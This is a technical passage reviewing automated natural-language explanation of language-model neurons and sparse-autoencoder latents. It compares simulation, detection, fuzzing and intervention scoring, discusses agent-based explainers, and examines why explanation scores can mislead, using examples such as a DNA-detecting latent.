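People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, but theirs also scored low, probably partly because many neurons may have no short description. Average scores rose slowly as the explainer model became more capable. They also rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Scores fell sharply as the model being explained got larger. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain.

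Bills and colleagues also tried adjusting the unit to fit its description. They started from a random direction in the activations of layer 10 and had GPT-4 describe it. Then they held the simulator's predictions fixed and used gradients to adjust the direction so that its activations matched them better. After several rounds, such directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions because the procedure optimized them for the score. Even so, the result was an early sign that a model may contain units that are easier to describe than its neurons.

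The prompt was another weak point, because Lee and colleagues found that a list of tokens and numbers is hard to read and takes up about four times as many tokens as the text alone. Their best alternative shows each excerpt as normal text, followed by a list of the tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. This shortened the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959 and, with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the prompts performed about equally well, so a hard-to-read format mainly hurts weaker explainers. Later pipelines generally mark the important tokens within the text.

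A high correlation doesn't guarantee a good description either. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident descriptions.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation becomes expensive for dictionaries with millions of latents. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline using Llama 3.1. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues developed the pipeline further in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025).

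Most of the saving comes from a simpler test. A latent is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variance in its activations comes from whether it fires rather than how strongly. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a description as a classifier that should separate passages where the latent fires from passages where it doesn't.

In detection, a language model called the scorer reads the description and a handful of passages, and picks out the ones that should activate the latent. EleutherAI divided each latent's activations into ten bands by strength, drew five passages from each band, and added 20 random passages that did not activate the latent. The score is the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the scorer's success rates on activating and non-activating passages. If the scorer recognizes 40 of the 50 activating passages and rejects 18 of the 20 non-activating ones, the balanced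 accuracy is (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Fuzzing tests the description at the level of tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the right tokens are marked. EleutherAI used 70 activating passages per latent. It marked tokens on which the latent fired in 50 of them, and the same average number of tokens on which the latent did not fire in the other 20.

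The two tests catch different mistakes. Suppose a latent fires on "the" only in legal documents, and its description is "the word *the*". The description does well on fuzzing because the correct markers always surround "the". It does badly on detection because nearly every passage contains that word, and the scorer will accept all that do. The description "legal documents" would do well on detection but badly on fuzzing, because it doesn't indicate which word should be marked.

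Random passages can fail to show that an explanation is too broad if the word it describes is rare. EleutherAI considers a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad, but 20 random passages may not contain "stop" at all, so the score would miss the error. EleutherAI also experimented with a harder test, using passages that activate latents whose decoder directions are similar to that of the latent being scored.

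Paulo and colleagues compared the cost of these tests and how well they agree with human judgement. People rated 81 descriptions against about 700 passages on a four-point scale, and the last column gives the rank correlation between those ratings and each score.

| Test | What the scorer does | Cost per 100,000 latents with Llama 70B | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
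| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the right ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Judges whether a passage activates the latent | $588 | 0.59 |

In simulation, the scorer can predict a whole passage in one pass if its provider reveals the probabilities of tokens in the prompt. Otherwise, it has to work through the passage token by token.

An even cheaper test compares numerical embeddings of the description and the passages. It costs about $50 per 100,000 latents, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with the human ratings. It could still filter out clearly bad descriptions before a more expensive test. For most purposes, fuzzing and detection together seem like the better choice, since they cost less than simulation and their scores match human ratings about as well.

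The tests that need less compute also made it practical to score descriptions on weak activations as well as strong ones. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer shown only the passages with the strongest activations writes concise, specific descriptions that often miss the weaker cases. An explainer shown passages from the whole range covers more of those cases, but its descriptions can become too vague. The older practice of explaining and scoring on only the strongest activations hides this trade-off.

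Their standard prompt contains 40 passages of 32 tokens each, and writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million latents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only slightly better at explaining latents than Llama 3.1 70B, and asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't significantly help.

### Training a better explainer

Researchers can generate many explanations for a neuron and keep the best. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organization Transluce did this for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Neurons in this model can take large negative values as well as positive ones, so each neuron gets two descriptions, one for each sign.

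Candidate explanations for the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron in the final layer, a description about technical information scored 0.01, while one listing word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. As the number of candidates grows, the average score of the best one rises along a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Scoring so many candidates with a large simulator would have been too slow, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to read a description and a passage and output the activations directly. They then generated 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to write descriptions like the best ones. They would have needed about 150 candidates from the original GPT-4o mini to match 50 from the fine-tuned version. They generated 25 candidates for each description in the final database.

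On 100 random neurons, the chosen descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The expert saw the same kind of passages, could revise each description after seeing its score, and took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that pace, one person would need about 55,000 hours to write both descriptions for every neuron. The automatic descriptions cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

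Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator on descriptions from a similar explainer, which may have inflated the automatic descriptions' lead over the expert's. With an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, the automatic descriptions still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34, so the lead is probably real, though small.

The drop from 0.61 to 0.38 also shows how much a score depends on the simulator, since the descriptions hadn't changed. The score of 0.61 is about four times the average of 0.15 for GPT-2 XL, but the explainers weren't necessarily four times as good, because the subject model, the corpus and the mix of passages also differed. Choi and colleagues used 20 strongly activating passages for every five random ones.

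### Agents that test their own descriptions

The explainers described so far choose among hypotheses using text that someone else selected. If a latent fires on "can't" in every passage, the explainer can't tell whether it would also fire on "won't". A researcher would try "won't", and an agent can do the same. MAIA, a 2024 system for vision models, worked this way with generated and edited images.

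In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built such an agent for the latents of language models. GPT-5 first reads the ten passages that activate a latent most strongly and proposes several hypotheses. For each one, it writes a test sentence that should activate the latent. The system runs the sentence through the subject model and the sparse autoencoder and returns the latent's activation. GPT-5 then accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries another sentence. Finally, it combines the accepted hypotheses, so the description of a polysemantic latent can have several parts.

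Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts automatic descriptions of latents. Neuronpedia described one latent in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B as responding to negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". SAGE also checked that a sentence about locking a door did not activate a Gemma 2 2B latent that responds to locks in multithreaded code.

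The evaluation used two measures. Predictive accuracy is the usual correlation between simulated and true activations. For generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the description alone. The score is the share of those sentences on which the latent's activation exceeds half of its highest value in the original ten passages.

Averaged over four layers in each of three models, generative accuracy was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia. The gap in predictive accuracy was smaller, with 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. Both systems used GPT-5 to write the descriptions, so the difference doesn't come from a stronger explainer.

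SAGE's larger gain is in generative accuracy, the measure that most resembles its own method, in which an agent writes sentences and checks whether the latent fires. This measure shows which inputs cause the latent to fire but not how the latent affects the model's behavior, although Han and colleagues call it a test of causal validity.

The sample was also small, at ten latents per layer, or 120 in all. A single round of testing used at least 26,500 tokens, about 27 times as many as EleutherAI's complete explanation prompt. An agent therefore makes more sense for a few latents that matter to an investigation than for a whole dictionary.

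*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop for polysemantic neurons. Its agents break a neuron's activations into separate meanings, cluster them and refine a description of each cluster using the neuron's actual responses. Liu and colleagues report a higher correlation with true activations than single-pass methods achieve.

### Descriptions based on outputs and weights

Even a perfect description of when a unit activates can fail to explain what it does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might raise the probability that the next word starts with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The activating passages would look the same in both cases.

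The inputs that activate a latent don't always help explain it. EleutherAI found a latent in Pythia, a family of small research models, that fired on various function words and punctuation marks. Llama found no meaningful pattern in these inputs, but it could explain the latent once it was given the output tokens the latent promotes most, which were "her", "she", "herself" and their variants.

That list comes from the weights alone. If d is the latent's decoder column and W_U is the unembedding matrix, the product

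W_U · d

contains one number for each token in the vocabulary. A large positive number means that the latent's direction raises that token's logit. The calculation needs no text and takes a single matrix multiplication, but it covers only the direct path to the output. If later layers transform what the latent writes, the list can be misleading or meaningless.

When EleutherAI gave the explainer extra information of this kind for latents in general, average scores hardly changed. But its tests measured only how well a description predicts which inputs activate a latent. "Promotes feminine pronouns" could accurately describe the Pythia latent and still fail these tests, because it doesn't directly tell the scorer which passages contain the right punctuation marks.

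Paulo and colleagues devised intervention scoring for such cases. They have the subject continue a prompt twice, once normally and once with an intervention on the latent. A scorer then estimates how probable the description is after reading each continuation. If z is the description, i the text generated with the intervention and g the normal text, the score is

S = average of [ log p(z | i) − log p(z | g) ]

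Suppose the scorer gives the description "words about reputation" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the normal text and 1 in 50 after the altered text. That pair contributes log 20, or about 3. For a description unrelated to the change, the pair contributes about zero.

A strong enough intervention can make almost any latent look interpretable, because the model may produce the same few words whatever the prompt. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions of the same strength. Paulo and colleagues measure strength as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention.

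When the test was applied to latents from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, those from the trained dictionary scored higher than those from a randomly initialized one, especially under stronger interventions. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Some latents that looked uninterpretable from their inputs had clear effects on the output. One had a detection score of only 0.6 but made the model write about reputation. A low fuzzing or detection score is therefore weak evidence that a latent is meaningless.

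According to Han and colleagues, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) proposes describing latents by both the inputs that activate them and their effects on the model's output.

Another approach uses the subject model to explain its own latents. Paulo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kharlapenko and others, in which the prompt asks for the meaning of a placeholder word. While the model processes the prompt, the experimenters insert the latent's direction into the residual stream at the placeholder's position, and they use the model's continuation as the description. This could take fewer resources than the usual pipeline, since it needs neither a second model nor a collection of activating passages. But the model will continue the prompt even if it has no suitable word for that direction, so its descriptions need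 the same tests as any others.

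## How far can an explanation score be trusted?

The description "the word *stop*" can be read as claiming that a latent fires on "stop", that it fires only on "stop", and that the model uses it for something to do with "stop". A description can be right about one of these three claims and wrong about the others, and most scores test only one or two.

### Too broad and too narrow

One EleutherAI latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". In a hypothetical corpus of a million tokens, "stop" appears 100 times, including 20 times after "don't" and 10 times after "won't", so the latent fires 30 times. Precision is the share of tokens fitting the description that activate the latent, so it tests whether the latent fires on what is described. Recall is the share of the latent's activations that the description covers, so it tests whether the latent fires only on what is described. F1,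 their harmonic mean, is high only when both are high.

| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correlation column assumes that the latent always fires at the same strength and that the simulator predicts 1 on every token that fits the description and 0 elsewhere.

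Balanced accuracy, the usual measure for detection, gives the broad description almost the same score as the correct one, because its 70 wrong predictions are a tiny fraction of the almost one million tokens on which the latent is inactive. Those errors do lower the correlation over the whole corpus, but simulation scores come from a few excerpts, which may not contain any "stop" on which the latent is inactive. Detection and simulation can both show that the narrow description is wrong if some of the activating passages contain "won't stop".

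Tests that generate sentences from the description, such as SAGE's generative accuracy, have the opposite weakness and can miss that a description is too narrow. "*Stop* after *don't*" gets full marks because nothing prompts the writer to try "won't stop". The broad description loses marks if the writer produces a sentence about a bus stop, but not if the writer happens to produce only "don't stop".

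### Testing the most confident descriptions

Huang and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured both kinds of error in OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They drew 300 neurons at random from those with a GPT-4 score of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, while OpenAI reported just over 1,000.

To measure precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit a neuron's description and put each into a sentence. Precision was the share of these on which the neuron fired. To measure recall, GPT-3.5 judged whether text from a large corpus that made the neuron fire fit the description. Precision averaged 0.64, so on average a neuron stayed silent on about a third of the phrases that its description covered. Recall averaged 0.50, so about half of the text that made a neuron fire didn't fit its description. The mean F1 was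 0.56. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's descriptions contained some information. But among the 300, the correlation between F1 and the GPT-4 score was −0.1. All the scores were above 0.8, so they could not vary much, but this result is still no reason to trust a score of 0.95 more than one of 0.8.

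Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The description's precision is 0.5. OpenAI scored each neuron on five top-activating excerpts and five random ones, and the error can show up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If a share p of excerpts do, the probability is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With p at 0.1 percent, the score misses the error about 99.5 percent of the time.

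Some errors also depend on how one reads the description. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks, and more than 30 percent of OpenAI's descriptions contain the vague phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that descriptions might be better written in a programming language, though this would lose much of the appeal of a plain-language label.

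### Sanity checks for metrics

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used the two kinds of error to test the metrics themselves. They start from a correct description, written as a yes-or-no label for every input. One check randomly deletes half of the yes labels, which makes the description too narrow. The other randomly adds yes labels until their number doubles, which makes it too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. They count a metric as passing if the score drops noticeably for more than 90 percent of units, both on real vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

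The table gives the share of real units on which some common metrics fell.

| Metric | Labels halved | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union (the overlap between activations and labels, divided by everything that either covers) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures occurred on units that rarely fire, as sparse autoencoder units are meant to. But correlation failed when half the sample came from the strongest activations, because such a sample contains few inputs that could show a description is too broad.

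Passing is a minimum requirement, but it seems to predict usefulness. Oikarinen and colleagues also took neurons with a known function, such as those in the output layer of an image classifier, and tested whether each metric ranked the correct descriptions above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

Uniform sampling takes a lot of compute for a latent that fires once in a million tokens. Searching for the text most likely to prove the description wrong takes less. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, select non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. For the description "the word *stop*", an example would be "the next stop is ours". They report that this exposes biases in existing methods, whose descriptions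 tend to be too broad. They also write each description as a set of components, so that a polysemantic latent can have several.

The choice of counterexamples matters most for abstract labels. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) examines latents labelled "reasoning" because they fire more on worked solutions than on other text. Worked solutions also contain phrases like "step by step" and "therefore". The paper argues that a sparsity rule can favour such phrases over the reasoning because they vary less. A researcher can check by inserting "therefore" into text that contains no reasoning. If the latent fires, the label is wrong, however well it scored on ordinary passages.

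### Does the model use the unit?

A neuron can respond reliably to years without affecting the model's output about them. Huang and colleagues test for such an effect with a form of activation patching. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model outputs 2024. They run the same prompt again but set the neuron's activation to its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses this neuron to represent the year, the output should change to 2001. The score is the share of prompt pairs on which the output changes as predicted.

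This experiment covered far more than the top-scoring neurons. The chosen concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, accounted for about 80,000 descriptions, or 27 percent of the total. The tasks included converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming a capital city. For each task, Huang and colleagues replaced a growing share of a layer's neurons, from 1 to 100 percent. They chose which to replace first in three ways: at random, by the GPT-4 score of a relevant description, or by how selectively the neurons fired on the relevant tokens in the test prompts.

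Neurons chosen by GPT-4 score did about as well as randomly chosen ones on most tasks. For numbers, the high-scoring neurons did better than random, but still far worse than neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that fired most selectively accounted for 80 percent of the effect. The layer therefore carried the information, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons carried it.

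The comparison somewhat favours selection by activation, because that method used the test prompts themselves. The test is also hard for a single neuron to pass, because a neuron that carries a tenth of the information about the year will rarely change the answer alone. Huang and colleagues found no task on which replacing one neuron changed the answer. That is good evidence against using these labels to choose which neurons to edit, but a neuron labelled "years" may still contribute to the answer.

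### High scores on untrained transformers

If a score reflects what a model has learned, it should collapse when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which they revised in January 2026, tested this on the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

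- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control that keeps the trained weights but gives each token a fresh random embedding every time it occurs

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. Each score was the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. On Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider at the smallest sizes, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer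 from a random one. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text didn't change the pattern in the models where Heap and colleagues tried it.

What differed was the kind of latent. One from the untrained 6.9B model fired on "trainers" whether the passage was about tennis coaches, running shoes or medical simulators. It is easy to describe because it tracks a single token. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

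H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on each distinct token. A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, and some latents had both high entropy and a high score. In randomised models, entropy generally stayed low, and the latents with higher entropy tended to score worse.

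Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the high scores. Text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve. If an input x is a sum of sparse features z along the directions in a matrix D, so that x = Dz, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not the features. Alternatively, random layers may create sparse structure. In small experiments, the outputs of a random MLP were easier to encode sparsely than its inputs, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues do not settle which explanation matters more in transformers.

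They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. The high scores on random models may be correct, since "fires on *trainers*" is true of that latent, but it would be wrong to infer from the score that the model had learned to compute something.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the trained language model but freezes some parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders still had interpretability scores comparable to those of fully trained ones. Even with a frozen random encoder, about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. Intervention scoring, described in the previous section, did separate a trained dictionary from a random one in Gemma 2 9B. Tests of a latent's effects may therefore be better at detecting what training adds, though that comparison covered only one layer.

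### Scoring without reading the explanation

A scorer may also do well because the test's design gives away the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored by Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 small latents. The activating passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3 percent of them. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

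Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from its code and had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. If the marks on non-activating passages were in random places instead, the rule would score 0.880. Another rule uses only the number of marks, which doesn't depend on that inference. Non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9, and this rule scored 0.969.

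Other pipelines have different cues. EleutherAI's current software marks the same position in every non-activating passage, and a rule based on that position reached 0.978. The software also takes 10 of its 50 test passages from the set it showed the explainer. OpenAI's simulation data lists each neuron's five most strongly activating excerpts before the others. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere gave a correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw the order, so it can't have used this cue.

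It is less clear whether scorers exploit the cues. On the first 50 latents, three language models each saw 16 items that the ninth-token rule got wrong, and answered 14 or 15 of them correctly. The models tended to be more accurate on latents where counting marks worked well, but they may have used the count or those latents may just be easier. Chen also used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, to score 49 latents on both the stored passages and passages cut at random points. The average correlation fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the new ones, but the two rankings of latents were similar (rank correlation 0.732). The new passages were also longer and had a different mix of activating and random text, so the cue may not explain the whole drop.

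Chen proposes several controls. One cuts passages at random points to remove the position cue, and the best rule based on position alone then scored 0.015. Another, which Chen hasn't built, would remove the other cues in fuzzing by drawing the marks on non-activating passages from the same distribution as those on activating ones. A third gives the scorer another latent's description, which should make it fail. On the new passages, this swap lowered Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.194 to 0.019, so both scores depended on the descriptions.

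For simulation, Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The first part reflects which tokens fire within a passage, and the second which passages are more active overall. r_w and r_b are the correlations at those two levels, while η² and η̂² are the shares of the true and simulated variance that lie between passages. Of Jev's 0.331, 0.285 came from within passages. The within-passage part is the relevant one for judging whether a description identifies particular tokens.

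Even a test without such cues can give unstable results. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) finds that choices in the scoring pipeline together affect scores more than the autoencoder's architecture does. Average scores can stay steady while the top-ranked latents change with the corpus or the sample of passages. Detection was the most stable metric, and fuzzing was unreliable in every condition. EleutherAI had already noticed that its fuzzing scorer often failed to recognise wrongly marked passages. The close match between fuzzing and human ratings, reported in the previous section, therefore seems a weaker reason to rely on fuzzing. A difference of a few points between the scores of two papers' autoencoders means little unless both papers used the same pipeline.

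### What each claim requires

For any of the three claims, the scorer should do better with the real description than with a shuffled one, and better than the best rule that ignores descriptions, on the same items. The explainer should not have seen the test passages, and a second sample, preferably from another corpus, should give a similar score.

The claim that a unit fires on something needs a test of precision, which measures how often the unit fires on text that fits the description. That text has to be chosen without regard to whether the unit fires, and it can include generated sentences or close counterexamples. A test of the description "the word *stop*" is of little use if it leaves out phrases like "bus stop", because the unit may fire only on the verb.

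Testing the claim that a unit fires only on what its explanation describes requires measuring recall on passages drawn from the unit's whole range of activations, including weak ones. High recall alone is easy to get, because "any English word" covers everything the "stop" latent fires on. Recall is therefore useful only alongside precision, or as part of a metric that falls in both of Oikarinen and colleagues' checks, such as F1.

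To show that a model uses a unit for a particular purpose, a researcher needs to predict how the output will change, then intervene on the unit. The effect should be larger than for random units and at least as large as for units chosen by activation alone. If intervening on one unit has no effect, the researcher can repeat the test on a group, as a later section describes for whole circuits. To claim that the model also learned the unit in training, the researcher should check that the same pipeline gives a worse result on a randomised copy of the model.

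## What do sparse autoencoders and automated explanations add to each other?

A sparse autoencoder's latents come without names, and the dictionary Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 has 16 million of them. Describing them all would take 960,000 hours, or about 480 working years, at the pace of Choi and colleagues' human expert. A language model could do it for about $3,200 at the price Paulo and colleagues estimate for their pipeline.

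Automated explanation also needs the sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A polysemantic neuron may have no short, accurate description, however good the prompt, and the dictionary is supposed to supply units that have one.

### A latent for DNA

One latent in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 4,096 activates on long strings of the capital letters A, C, G and T, the usual notation for DNA sequences. Nobody specified DNA as a feature to find, and a researcher examining individual neurons would probably have missed it. DNA makes up a very small part of the text that activates the neuron most closely correlated with the latent. The neuron with the largest weight in the latent's direction has no DNA among the examples that activate it most strongly.

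Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote the descriptions for this dictionary. For each latent, it received 49 passages: ten with the strongest activations, 24 from the rest of the range, five random ones, and ten in which the latent's top tokens appear in other contexts. The last group matters for DNA because the token "CAT" also occurs in text about pets. Claude also received the output tokens that the latent promotes and suppresses most.

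For a few latents, Bricken and colleagues also wrote a rule that could check the interpretation without a language model. For DNA, the rule is the sign of

log( P(s | DNA) / P(s) )

Here P(s | DNA) is the probability of the string s if its letters are random, each with probability 1/4, and P(s) is the product of the ordinary frequencies of its tokens. Suppose "CATGAC" is two tokens, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 in normal text. Then P(s | DNA) is 1/4⁶, or about 1 in 4,000, while P(s) is 1 in 10 billion, so the logarithm is positive and the rule classifies the string as DNA.

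The rule's output correlated at 0.8 with the latent's activations. In all but two of the disagreements that Bricken and colleagues show, the text was DNA in a format the rule didn't cover, such as "TGG AGT" with a space. The latent therefore detected DNA better than the correlation indicates.

Once a dictionary's latents have labels, a biologist can search the labels for "DNA" or "genetics". Researchers can also search by example. Cunningham and colleagues found an apostrophe latent by running a sentence containing "don't" through the model and checking which latent fired most strongly on the apostrophe. Their dictionary had separate apostrophe latents for different contexts, such as "we'll" and "wouldn't". Searching by example works without labels, but the researcher needs a suitable sentence and still has to find out what the latent responds to.

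The next step is to check the latent's causal effect on the model's output. The DNA latent raises the logits of fragments such as "AGT" and "GCC", as expected from its label. It also fires on the "5'-" in "5'-TCT", which introduces a DNA sequence but isn't part of it. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed.

A developer could use such a latent to flag when a model is processing genetic sequences, including sequences in formats that a hand-written rule misses. However, the latent sometimes does not activate on the first few tokens of a sequence, so it could miss short ones.

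### The same explainer on neurons and latents

The DNA latent is a hand-picked success. If latents are better units in general, an explainer should describe them better than it describes neurons.

Bricken and colleagues first tested this by having one author rate 162 latents and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. He used passages from the whole range of activations. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means he couldn't even form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. Claude's descriptions also predicted activations better for latents than for neurons. Claude then used the descriptions to judge whether a unit promotes a given output token, and was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

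Some of this advantage comes from the set-up. Bricken and colleagues left out 460 latents that never or almost never fired. Latents are also much sparser than neurons. In the random passages, 88 percent of latent activations were zero, compared with 54 percent for neurons. When they reweighted the activation scores to match how often each unit fires in ordinary text, the scores of many latents fell close to zero, while those of neurons changed less. But this correction puts nearly all the weight on passages where the latent doesn't fire, so a few false positives can ruin the score of a good description.

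Another weakness of the activation scores is that latents from a randomised copy of the transformer had a higher median score than those from the real one, because many of the randomised copy's latents fired on a single token. The human ratings and the output-token test favoured the real model, so they are better evidence that latents outperform neurons.

Cunningham and colleagues used weaker baselines. They compared latents in the residual stream of Pythia-70M with the stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components (directions whose values look least like a bell curve). The latents scored far higher than these baselines in the early layers, about the same as independent components in layer 4, and barely higher than the baselines in the final layer. Even in layer 1, the first five latents in the dictionary had an average score of only 0.31.

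The residual stream's coordinates were no easier to describe than random directions, so outscoring them is little evidence that latents are easier to describe than MLP neurons. In the MLP layers, many latents did have better descriptions than the neurons. But in a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to score, and scoring only those may make the method look better than it is.

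Their dictionaries with fewer latents than the stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, which also complicates the usual explanation for why latents are readable. The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, but the extra room for features didn't make each latent easier to describe.

Paulo and colleagues tried to remove the advantage of sparsity by counting only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token. The Gemma dictionaries have roughly 30 to 70 active latents per token, so the 32-neuron version is a fairly close match. Llama 3.1 70B described and scored every kind of unit. The table gives median scores.

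| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents, residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents, MLP output | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
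| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Randomly initialised dictionary | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Keeping just the most active neurons helps only slightly, so sparsity alone probably doesn't explain the gap between latents and neurons. The comparison still somewhat favours latents, because they were trained to work in small groups, while the neurons were cut down only after training. The most active neurons also may not be the most important ones.

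The Llama neurons scored no better than a random dictionary, but Choi and colleagues got good scores on neurons from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The two measures aren't comparable, but a good part of the reason for the neurons' low scores may be how researchers describe them. A later section covers whether neurons can replace latents in circuits.

### When the concept is known in advance

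A label that predicts activations well may still have no practical use. One test is to build a probe, a simple classifier that detects a chosen property from a model's activations. If latents match the concepts people care about, they should make good inputs for a probe, especially when training data are scarce or unreliable.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on them. The five baselines, including an ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network, used the model's activations directly.

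Kantamneni and colleagues then measured how much a practitioner would gain from having latent probes as an extra option. On each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data, once with latent probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, a latent probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including latent probes slightly lowered the average test score. An extra candidate can lower the test score because it sometimes gets the best validation score by luck.

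Latents didn't help on average when there were as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5 percent of the data. They also did no better in a direct comparison with logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were flipped.

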